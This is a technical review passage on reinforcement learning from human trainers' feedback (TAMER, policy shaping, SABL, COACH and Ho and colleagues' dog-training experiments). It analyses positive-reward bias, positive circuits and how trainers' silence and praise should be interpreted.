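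With a programmer's usual reward of −1 per step, a starting value of zero is optimistic. Each visit lowers a cell's value, so the agent explores unvisited cells because they look better than familiar ones. Human reward is mostly positive, which makes zero a pessimistic starting value and leads the agent to favor familiar cells. The full planner avoids this problem because value spreads across the whole map within a fraction of a second.

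As in the episodic task, lack of feedback makes this worse, because the trainer can't reward steps near the water until the robot takes them.

This difficulty is separate from the positive circuits problem, because here the objective may favour the water but the planner doesn't find out.

### Could the values start higher?

The textbook remedy is to start with high values so that the robot explores whatever is unfamiliar. Knox and Stone rejected it in 2013 for larger tasks. A robot that explores everything has to do many things its trainer has already punished, and people would find this exhausting and conclude that the robot was ignoring them. The reward model also changes constantly. Resetting all values to a high level after each change discards what the program has worked out, while the effect of setting them high only at the start has worn off by the time the model improves.

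By 2015 they were slightly more hopeful about starting the reward model's predictions at a mildly optimistic value or at an estimate of the trainer's average reward. The second idea seems sensible because an unvisited cell would then look about as good as a typical familiar one. They left it for later work.

Four years later, Li and colleagues used one demonstration to give the model its first predictions. The trainer steered the robot to the goal once, and the program inferred a reward function that would explain the route, so the local planner had predicted rewards along the whole route before training began. At γ = 0.9 and 0.99, agents with a demonstration learned an optimal route within three or four episodes, compared with five to eight without one. At γ = 0 and 0.7, where the planner depends less on predictions for distant cells, the demonstration shortened learning by only about one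 episode.

These results come from the single expert trainer, who gave mostly negative feedback. With negative rewards, zero is an optimistic starting value, so the problem may have been milder for these agents than for those of a generous trainer. The experiment therefore supports demonstrations as a remedy, but it did not test them with mostly positive feedback, where they are most needed.

### Does a continuing task still help a local planner?

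Knox and Stone also had 18 people train the local planner in the episodic version. Overall, it succeeded about as well as in the continuing version, and none of their three measures showed a difference close to significant (all p > 0.49). Making the task continuing evidently helps little if the agent rarely reaches the state that would end an episode.

Two smaller results also favoured the continuing version. In the episodic version, trainers who gave a higher proportion of praise again had less successful agents (correlation −0.50, p = 0.035), and in the continuing version this relationship disappeared. Of the agents that completed a trip by the shortest route early on, seven of nine later got worse in the episodic version, compared with four of 11 in the continuing one (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if trainers praise an agent more once it performs well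 and so make new loops attractive.

They suspect that the episodic version had an advantage that hid these benefits. Its trainers could succeed by giving only punishment. In a continuing task, equal punishment at every step teaches the agent nothing.

The mountain car recordings gave a clearer result. Knox and Stone reused the 19 frozen reward models and the same Sarsa(λ) learner, which also updates only the states it has visited, but made the task continuing by sending the car back to a start position whenever it reached the hilltop. The continuing version was better at every tested γ from 0.3 upwards, with statistically significant differences. The gain was under 5 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 and 153 steps at γ = 0.99. In the episodic version, almost all the models had produced the worst possible score of 400 steps at γ = 0.99, so the new average must have been around 240.

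That is still poor driving. In the continuing version, performance was best at γ = 0.7 and fell steadily at higher values, with especially bad results above 0.9. The advantage of γ = 0.7 over γ = 0 was about 8 steps and could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

Several differences from the grid world could explain why the continuing version helped here. The recorded trainers had seen complete drives to the hilltop, so the reward models covered the whole route, and the learner sometimes made random moves that could take it out of a familiar area. The experiment suggests that a continuing task can help a local learner whose reward model already covers the route to the goal. Because it used recorded rewards, it did not test how well such a learner would do with a live trainer.

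### A pit near the start

In all these tasks, the robot could finish only by succeeding. For their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit to the grid world, closer to the start than the water, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. Reaching either the pit or the water ended the attempt in the episodic version, while in the continuing version it sent the robot back to the start and later rewards still counted. Punishment alone would no longer work in the episodic version, so trainers had to distinguish good endings from bad ones.

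All agents had γ = 0.99. The website assigned people at random to the full or the local planner, in the continuing or the episodic version. After exclusions there were 15 trainers for the full planner in the continuing task, 16 for the full planner in the episodic task, and 14 for the local planner in each. The table gives the p-values for the comparisons:

| Comparison | Better result | Reached the water ten times | Number of trips completed | Time to first arrival |
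|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner, continuing or episodic | Continuing | < 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Continuing task, full or local planner | Full | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Episodic task, full or local planner | Local | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.52 |
| Local planner, continuing or episodic | Neither | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The first row is the best evidence for the continuing version in all of this work. The two earlier grid-world studies of VI-TAMER took place at different times, and their populations of trainers may have differed. Here a single experiment randomly assigned people to a version, and the gap in success is too large to attribute to small groups or the number of tests.

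In the third row, the weaker, local planner did better than the full planner. Knox and Stone think the full planner was good at finding positive circuits, which the local planner often missed. They conclude that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." So improving the planning of an agent with the wrong objective can make its behaviour worse.

The last row contradicts their prediction that the pit would increase the benefit of the continuing version by removing the all-punishment strategy, which might have been helping the episodic one. For the local planner, it made no detectable difference. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence of one.

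Local planners also seemed to do better here than in the grid world without a pit. The researchers suggest that the pit may have helped because a robot that went there received feedback on cells it would otherwise have missed, some of which were useful on the way to the water. They are wary of reading much into the comparison, since the people came from different experiments.

### Myopic learning for applications, continuing tasks for research

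Knox and Stone drew a general rule from the six experiments in their article. If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing, even when an episodic version would seem more natural.

They recommended myopic learning for applications at that time, because practical tasks would usually be too large for a full planner. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, had likewise judged TAMER better than the best far-sighted methods on many complex tasks, and had used it to teach a physical robot, Nexi, to follow its trainer or keep away. Myopic learning remained practical for work with the public. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used TAMER to let 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play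 a version of the video game *Super Mario*.

Knox and Stone recommended that researchers pursue far-sighted learning, probably in continuing tasks, because they expected the greatest future gains to come from agents that learn what the trainer wants to achieve. The unsolved problem was making such agents work when the planner cannot cover every state. They suggested starting with tasks that have many separate states and one stored value for each, where a researcher can still inspect what went wrong, before moving to tasks with continuous states, such as driving a car up a hill.

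## Learners that treat feedback as a judgement of the action, 2013 to 2018

Converting the task to a continuing one changed when the sum of human reward stops, but the agent still tried to maximize that sum. Several methods from 2013 onwards instead treat praise as evidence that an action was right and criticism as evidence that it was wrong, and use this evidence to estimate what the trainer wants the agent to do.

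In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues give a good argument for treating feedback as a judgement of the action. If the agent adds up its rewards, a trainer has to punish a bad move by more than all the praise the agent will later earn for limiting the damage. To do that, the trainer would have to estimate the whole sequence in advance, which is much harder than judging a single move.

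The two-cell corridor and one lenient trainer are enough to compare the methods. From cell B, the right move is to the goal and the wrong one is back to A. Suppose the trainer praises 90% of right moves and 60% of wrong ones, and criticises the rest. If praise is +1 and criticism is −1, a right move earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. In the episodic version, an agent that adds up these rewards with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 will pace between the cells, because it values pacing at about 50 and going to the goal at 0.8.

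### Policy shaping

Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping in 2013. For each action in each state, the learner keeps d, the number of times the trainer praised it minus the number of times the trainer criticised it. It assumes that each judgement is correct with probability C, and that an action with no feedback is equally likely to be right or wrong. The probability that the action is right is then

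$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

Each piece of praise multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each criticism divides them by the same factor. At C = 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues used, the probability is 0.70 when d is 1, 0.84 when d is 2 and 0.99 when d is 5.

The learner also runs ordinary Q-learning on a reward that a programmer has written. It multiplies Q-learning's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Human feedback therefore affects which action the learner takes but never enters the return, so praise can't make a loop of actions valuable.

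Praise can still make a wrong action look right, and more feedback from the lenient trainer makes the mistake worse. After ten judgements of the wrong move in the corridor, this trainer has typically given six praises and four criticisms, so d is 2 and the learner gives the move an 84% probability of being right. After a hundred judgements, d is typically 20 and the probability is close to 100%.

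The error comes from using a single accuracy rate for right and wrong moves. This trainer praises 90% of right moves but criticises only 40% of wrong ones. Praise is therefore weak evidence, since it is only 1.5 times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, while criticism is four times as likely after a wrong move. From the same six praises and four criticisms, a learner that used both rates would calculate a 4% probability that the move is right.

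The formula also treats repeated judgements as independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may well do so again. A trainer who is lenient about a particular mistake would repeat the misjudgement in this way.

The harm is limited, though. An action without feedback has a probability of 0.5, so praise can at most double its weight, while criticism can reduce it almost to zero. The programmed reward can also correct the error. With Cederborg and colleagues' settings, Q-learning gives an action worth 10 points more than another nearly 800 times the other's weight, which easily outweighs a doubling. When the programmed reward is good, surplus praise mostly slows learning, but a robot whose only reward comes from the trainer has no programmed reward to correct the error.

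Designers can also give encouragement a separate channel to try to keep it out of the feedback count, as Thomaz and Breazeal did in Sophie's Kitchen. According to Cederborg and colleagues, players then used the ordinary feedback less for encouragement.

### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping only with a simulated teacher. Cederborg and colleagues then tested it with 26 volunteers, using the game Pac-Man. The volunteers watched videos of games that the experimenters had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in learning came from the feedback and not from the agent's actions.

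The simulated teacher, or oracle, knew one policy that always won, and criticised any move that departed from it. The researchers gave each set of judgements to a new learner and averaged its expected score over 1,000 games:

| Source of feedback | Smaller board | Larger board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
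| People told that silence would mean "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' feedback was better than the oracle's, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This was probably because people approved of several ways to win, while the oracle criticised good moves that differed from its own. Some of the generosity of human trainers may likewise be approval of good alternatives, and comparing their praise with a single "correct" policy would wrongly count that approval as bias.

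People gave no feedback on 30% of moves on average. Learning improved when the program counted these silences as praise, even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. The videos showed fairly competent play, which may explain this result even if people don't mean approval when they stay silent. Because most of the moves were good, a data set that labelled every move good also worked significantly better than one that labelled every move bad. In the early games, the learner benefits from preferring a move that a human player made over one it has no information about.

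Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that they would need tasks with a different mix of good and bad moves to settle what a trainer's silence means. Their learners always found the best policy eventually, so the scores measure how much feedback speeds up learning, not whether it can make an agent succeed or fail.

### Who praises, who punishes and who stays silent

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied trainers' silence directly. The trainers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 places around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Since the correct edge was known, the researchers could calculate how often each trainer responded to correct and incorrect actions.

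They called a trainer balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the actions of each kind. A reward-focused trainer responded to most correct actions but not to most incorrect ones, and a punishment-focused trainer did the reverse. The table shows the number of training sessions of each type, with the Mechanical Turk column adding up the three studies that varied the agent's appearance:

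| Strategy | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Mostly silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Nobody had measured how much praise the robot deserved in Sophie's Kitchen, whereas these figures allow for the number of correct and incorrect actions. In both groups, trainers who preferred praise greatly outnumbered those who preferred punishment. But most of the paid workers used both praise and punishment, so the bias was far from universal. The volunteer results probably overstate it because the researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where many people train with rewards alone. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused.

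The trainers seldom praised wrong actions. On average, 8.5% of a volunteer's signals had the wrong sign, as did 3.4% of a worker's in the study with a dog and a robot. The trainers gave more praise than punishment mainly because they withheld punishment. They may praise wrong actions more often in harder tasks, since it is easy to see whether a dog is running towards a rat. But withholding punishment can create positive circuits even if a trainer never praises a mistake. If a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns silence, which the program counts as zero, going back and forth earns an average of 0.5 per step.

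The researchers also replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow, to see whether people were kinder to something they could sympathise with. Reward-focused training was about as common with the arrow (12% of sessions) as with the dog (14%), and neither of their comparisons between appearances was statistically significant. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% for the ordinary dog, but this difference could also be due to chance. Loftin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such features influenced people's strategies, a stronger claim than their tests support.

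### Silence as evidence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had introduced two learners that make use of these differences. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems right and with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. Then

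$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

For a strongly reward-focused trainer, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. Suppose the dog has four possible actions and no idea which is right, so each has a 25% probability of being right. If it tries one and the trainer is silent, that action's probability falls to 5%. An explicit punishment would have lowered it to 2%, so silence from this trainer is almost as informative as punishment.

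If the trainer is equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions, the same silence leaves the probability at 25%. If the trainer mostly punishes (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), the silence raises it to 67%.

SABL has to know the strategy in advance. The second learner, I-SABL, infers it from situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear. If the trainer was usually silent when the dog got those wrong, silence elsewhere probably means "wrong" too. For each situation it then chooses the action with the highest score

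$$\alpha\,(\text{praises} - \text{punishments}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

where α is positive and β is negative for a reward-focused trainer. If the program were certain of the reward-focused trainer above, one silence would count against an action about 0.6 times as much as one punishment.

In the first volunteer study, a version of SABL that ignored silence learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions. Two learners that averaged numeric rewards did so in 17% and 19%. One of these resembled TAMER and ignored silence, and the other resembled Cobot and counted silence as zero. SABL's large advantage can't be due to interpreting silence better, since this version ignored it. SABL also used only the last signal for each action, so a trainer could correct a mistake immediately, while the other two added up all the signals.

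The second study better isolates the effect of interpreting silence. I-SABL reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. The study had more dog trainers, who tended to let mistakes pass without comment, so interpreting their silence mattered more.

In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, a learner did worse with a wrong assumption about the meaning of a trainer's silence than with no assumption. With a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL identified the intended behaviour after 69 steps on average, while a version of SABL that ignored silence needed 153. When SABL assumed the trainer was punishment-focused, it failed in most runs because it treated every unpunished mistake as approved.

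Trainers can change strategy partway through a session. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that about 16% of the sessions in the first study that began as reward-focused ended as balanced, often after the dog had improved. In such sessions silence means something different early on than it does later, and neither algorithm allows for this. Cobot's regular users had gone further and stopped giving feedback when they were satisfied.

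None of these experiments tested positive circuits. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so it had no loop to repeat. On the grid, the learner considered only 192 policies, each the best route to some goal under some rule about obstacles, and none of them circled forever. Surplus praise could at most have made the learner pick the wrong goal. That is an advantage of this design, but the designer has to be able to list the plausible goals.

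Undeserved praise affects SABL strongly when ε is small. At ε = 0.05, a single instance of praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, whatever the trainer's strategy. Like TAMER, SABL may therefore keep repeating a mediocre action that a lenient trainer has praised.

### Feedback relative to the agent's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues questioned the assumption, shared by TAMER, policy shaping and SABL, that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how the agent usually behaves. In their experiment with the virtual dog, people rated the same detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 when the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 when it had taken the detour before, and −10.8 when it had previously taken the best route.

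They proposed that human feedback resembles the advantage of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where π is the agent's current policy and V is the average value of its actions in state s, weighted by how often it chooses them. Suppose the best route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the forbidden cells 2. For a dog that nearly always walks through the forbidden cells, the detour has an advantage of about +4. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the advantage of the same detour is about −4.

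The dog experiment supports this idea only in part. If the dog always takes the detour, its advantage is 6 − 6 = 0, so feedback in the steady group should have been neutral. Instead, that group's average feedback was the harshest, although not significantly different from the average for the dog that had got worse. People had seen examples of the best route beforehand and may have compared the dog with those. Their standard seems to depend partly on the agent's past behaviour.

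Positive-reward bias is a further difficulty. The advantages of the agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, average zero in every state:

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = 0$$

A trainer who followed the formula would therefore give no surplus praise overall, but 45 of the 46 TAMER trainers gave a surplus. If a trainer's impression of an agent lags behind its progress, an improving agent will keep exceeding expectations and receive extra praise. This could explain part of the surplus, but it hardly explains the praise for Tetris agents that never learned to clear lines.

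### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner around the advantage and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH has no reward model and no table of values. It stores a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the trainer's feedback f changes them directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged.

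Suppose the agent has two moves with equal preferences, so it picks each half the time. With a learning rate of 1, one praise raises the preference for the chosen move by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. The agent now picks the praised move 73% of the time. A second praise raises this to 82%, and each further one has a smaller effect.

Dividing by π(s, a) makes the update larger for rare moves. This matters for a trainer who is generous to everything. If every move in a state earns the same extra praise c, the average effect is

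$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\; c\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)} = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The common move gets many small pushes and the rare move gets a few large ones, and they balance. MacGlashan and colleagues include this in their convergence result, which allows feedback to differ from the true value of an action by any amount that is the same for all actions in that state.

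The balance holds only on average. An agent that happens to try the wrong move first and gets praise for it becomes more likely to repeat it, and this preference can last if the agent receives few signals or has a high learning rate.

### Why advantages do not reward looping

With deterministic moves, the advantage of an action can also be written as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)$$

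where r is the reward that defines the trainer's task. The last two terms are exactly the potential-based shaping reward of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the current value of each state as its potential. At γ = 1 they cancel around any loop, provided the values are finite and the policy stays fixed. The advantages around the loop then add up to the task reward around it, which is zero or less if the task pays only at the goal.

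Suppose the only reward in the corridor is 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.9. If the agent always paces between A and B, both cells have a value of 0, so each pacing step has an advantage of 0 and the move to the goal has an advantage of +1. Once the agent has learned to go to the goal, A has a value of 0.9 and B has a value of 1. The step back from B then has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and both correct steps have an advantage of 0. The trainer who created a positive circuit in this corridor kept giving +1 for the step from A to B long after the agent had learned it.

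Real trainers often do that. If COACH's agent already takes the best route, more praise is mostly harmless, though it makes the habit harder to change later. Praising a detour is more of a problem. With the two-move agent above, ten praises in a row for the detour raise its probability to 95%, so the trainer can praise the short route only about once in 20 attempts.

When the agent tries the short route, though, praising it once lowers the probability of the detour to 75%, because COACH makes large updates for rare moves. If the trainer keeps praising both routes equally, the agent again has no average tendency towards either. The trainer needs to praise the short route more than the detour, or stop praising the detour.

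### Five behaviours for a small robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

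The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- go to the cylinder, after the trainer had used the ball as a lure.

TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. It tended to forget one part while learning the next. The researchers traced the forgetting to TAMER's reward model. They first taught the robot to stay near the ball with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

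TAMER treats a small reward as a correction if its model predicted a larger one. If the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a signal of +1 lowers the prediction for staying, possibly below 3. Trainers therefore need to use a consistent scale. A person who praises warmly at first and more mildly later can undo what TAMER learned, even if they judge every action correctly. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal strengthens the action.

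One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately gave less praise as each behaviour improved. The experiment therefore shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, but not how well COACH performs with someone who keeps praising.

The robot also used a different update, which changed the preference for the chosen action directly instead of following the policy gradient. This removes the balance between common and rare actions. If every action received equal praise, the most common one would be reinforced most often, so surplus praise would strengthen whatever the robot already tended to do.

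### The same feedback in different learners

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on an 8-by-5 grid with simulated feedback and ran each combination 99 times. The direct path to the goal crossed six cells that the agent had to avoid, so the correct route took nine steps. Q-learning used a discount factor of 0.99.

One simulated trainer gave +1 for each correct action, +5 at the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 for other mistakes. It never praised a mistake and behaved much like Loftin's reward-focused trainers. Q-learning still fell into positive circuits, which are loops that earn net positive reward. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, alternating between a correct step and a mistake that receives 0 earns a discounted total of about 50, while the route to the goal earns about 13. TAMER did best with this feedback, and COACH was slightly behind.

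When feedback equaled the advantage, COACH did better than TAMER and Q-learning. TAMER performed very badly at first, and in 29% of runs it never improved. TAMER had to learn a target that changed whenever the agent did. Q-learning also performed poorly for most of the test and was still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs. However, the simulated trainer knew the agent's exact policy, which a person can only guess from watching.

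TAMER at γ = 0 therefore works best if people grade each action on a fixed scale, and COACH works best if they grade improvement. The dog experiment suggests that people do some of both.

For the lenient trainer in the corridor, TAMER does surprisingly well. After ten judgements of each move from B, the learners compare as follows:

| Learner | Goal | Back to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reward, γ = 0.99, episodic | 0.8 | About 50 | Paces |
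| TAMER, γ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Goes to the goal |
| Policy shaping, C = 0.7, no programmed reward | 0.999 | 0.84 | Goes to the goal 54% of the time |
| SABL, balanced trainer assumed | Net praise 8 | Net praise 2 | Goes to the goal |
| COACH, each signal credited to one action | Average push 0.8 | Average push 0.2 | Moves towards the goal on average |

Policy shaping is the weakest of the four alternatives here because it evaluates each action separately. The trainer praises both moves, so both look right and policy shaping barely distinguishes them. The other three methods compare the moves with each other, so they can identify the right one as long as the trainer praises it more.

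### When COACH starts adding up feedback

The COACH entry in the table depends on crediting each signal to a single action. The robot's version used eligibility traces, which also credit earlier actions, with the credit multiplied by a factor λ for each step back. For the +1 and −1 buttons λ was 0.95, so the credit halved in just under half a second. For the +4 button it was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the credit. That let the trainer reward a whole approach to the cylinder with one press.

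An action now gets credit for the praise that follows it, and λ acts much like a discount factor. If the trainer gives a surplus of c at every step, an early action can receive up to c/(1 − λ), which is 20c at λ = 0.95, but less if the episode ends soon. The learner therefore has an incentive to avoid the goal again, though this did not matter for the TurtleBot because its behaviours had no end state.

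Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined what COACH does when people give feedback other than advantages, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy when the feedback is plain rewards, or 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, because it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. Their variant, E-COACH, gives full credit to all earlier actions in the episode but multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ. On average, its updates then increase the discounted sum of feedback, as a conventional reinforcement learner's would.

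They argue that this is safe with right-or-wrong labels, because an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on, and any mistake removes a term. This is true if the labels continue forever. If the episode ends at the goal, the correct move from B in the corridor earns only 1, while pacing earns 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, which is worth more for any γ above about 0.62. The argument therefore holds for continuing tasks, or episodic ones in which the agent keeps receiving 1s after it finishes, but not for the usual episodic task.

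Shah and colleagues report that both E-COACH and Q-learning did well with such labels in their own 10-by-10 grid, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues' Q-learner had looped with similar ones. A lower discount factor or a different treatment of the goal could explain the disagreement.

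## What trainers mean by reward, and how general the bias is, 2015 to 2026

Policy shaping, SABL and COACH all treat praise as a comment on an action. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Mark Ho, a cognitive scientist then at Brown University, worked with Littman and other colleagues to test whether people mean it that way. They compared two ways a trainer might expect a learner to use feedback. The learner might try to collect as much reward as possible over time, like Q-learning with a high discount factor (γ), or it might treat feedback as a message that an action was right or wrong.

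The researchers used positive circuits, which are loops of actions whose rewards add up to more than zero, to distinguish the two. Trainers who expect the learner to collect reward should avoid creating these loops, because the learner would repeat them instead of finishing the task. Trainers who are only marking actions right or wrong have no reason to avoid them.

### A dog, a path and a garden

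In the task, a virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden. Trainers had to teach the dog to reach the house by the path and stay out of the garden.

Thirty-nine people on Mechanical Turk each watched 24 single moves, each made by a different dog, which covered every possible move from every tile. After each move, the trainer set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers told trainers that the two halves of the scale were equally strong. Because every trainer rated every move, the researchers did not have to extrapolate to places the learner had never visited.

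They then added up each trainer's rewards around a six-step loop. The dog goes up twice and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Four of these moves are good and two are bad. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers and averaged +1.20, or 0.2 a step. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 20. The direct route is worth at most 3.9, even with a trainer who gives treats for all four steps.

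Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these rewards in a longer 2019 article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They computed the optimal policy for each trainer's rewards at γ = 0.99, and 38 of the 39 policies contained a loop.

The researchers also ran a check that relied less on the slider's numbers. After the task, the trainers had said which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback. Thirty-five thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the trainer's answers implied that a dog would find it worthwhile, and a loop on the path only if feedback was positive in both directions. Again, 36 of the 39 trainers had created at least one loop that met these criteria. Most trainers evidently believed that a dog would accept some scolding for enough praise,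 but their feedback still let it gain by doing so.

### Circuits without surplus praise

These trainers' feedback averaged −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet nearly all of them created a positive circuit.

Whether balanced feedback was fair depends on how the moves are judged. Twelve of the 24 moves end on the path or at the house, and twelve end in the garden. A trainer who gave +1 for the first group and −1 for the second would average zero. But only eight moves lead forward along the path or out of the garden. A trainer who gave +1 for these and −1 for the rest would average −0.33, so by this standard the real trainers were lenient.

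Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers by their feedback and found both standards in use. Fifteen trainers mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which the researchers call state training. Only five of these 16 had left out the house when they described the task beforehand, so misunderstanding probably explains few of these cases. The remaining eight trainers fell into smaller groups.

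State training causes trouble even for learners that cope well with other kinds of feedback. Consider two idealised trainers who give only +1 and −1, one for progress and the other for the type of tile:

| Learner | Trainer rewards progress only | Trainer rewards every step onto the path |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Goes to the house | Cannot tell forward from back |
| γ = 0.99, episodic | Loops through the garden | Paces on the path |
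| γ = 0.99, continuing | Goes to the house | Earns the same by pacing as by finishing |

If the second trainer gives a little extra reward for entering the house, the far-sighted learner in the continuing version gains a reason to go there from anywhere on the path. The myopic learner benefits only on the last tile, because the extra reward is immediate only there. Real trainers may give such an extra, since people in a later experiment gave larger rewards for correct steps closer to the house.

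### Biscuits and words

The slider mixed physical rewards and punishments with verbal ones, and people might use the two differently. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half used a scale of harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. Thirty-six of the 40 people using the physical scale created a positive circuit, as did 35 of the 40 using the verbal one.

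People apparently gave biscuits in the same pattern as kind words. This fits the idea that they meant both as messages, but the same pattern would also appear if they simply translated "right" and "wrong" into whatever scale the experimenters provided.

### How long the praise lasts

Trainers might start with generous rewards and withdraw them once the dog knows the way. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog for eight "days" of up to six steps. The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. It improved over five days, behaved perfectly for two, and then walked the six-step loop.

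The loop's total reward still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers. The trainers had only slightly reduced their rewards for correct steps.

Another 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. This time they gave the loop an average reward of +0.19, which could differ from zero by chance. Rewards for correct steps on the path fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged 0.43 on the seventh day. At that rate, they would have taken about nine more days to reach zero.

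Trainers who use praise to label each correct step have no reason to praise less over time, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage theory implies that praise should stop once the dog has learned. In fact, praise declined but did not stop. Trainers' daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed the script (average correlation 0.95), so they did not keep praising an expert dog because they mistook it for a beginner.

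### Learners that exploit their trainers

The dogs in those experiments could not take advantage of a circuit. In three further experiments, with 180 people each, Ho and colleagues assigned each person one of six real learning programs to train. The program was shown as a dog in the first two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the third. The boy had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without walking on the white carpet.

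Four of the six programs maximised reward. Two of these planned with a map of the grid, much like VI-TAMER, and two used Q-learning. The remaining two programs treated feedback as evidence about which route the trainer had in mind, as SABL does. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, and a day ended early if the learner reached its goal. The task was therefore episodic, though ten steps were enough to walk the six-step loop once and then take the four-step route to the house.

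Before recruiting anyone, the researchers ran 1,000 simulated trainers with each program. One kind rewarded only the final step into the house, and punished walking backwards or entering the garden. All six programs learned from this feedback, so a trainer could teach the task to a reward maximiser within ten days. Another kind also rewarded each good step along the way, and succeeded mainly with the two programs that interpreted feedback as a message.

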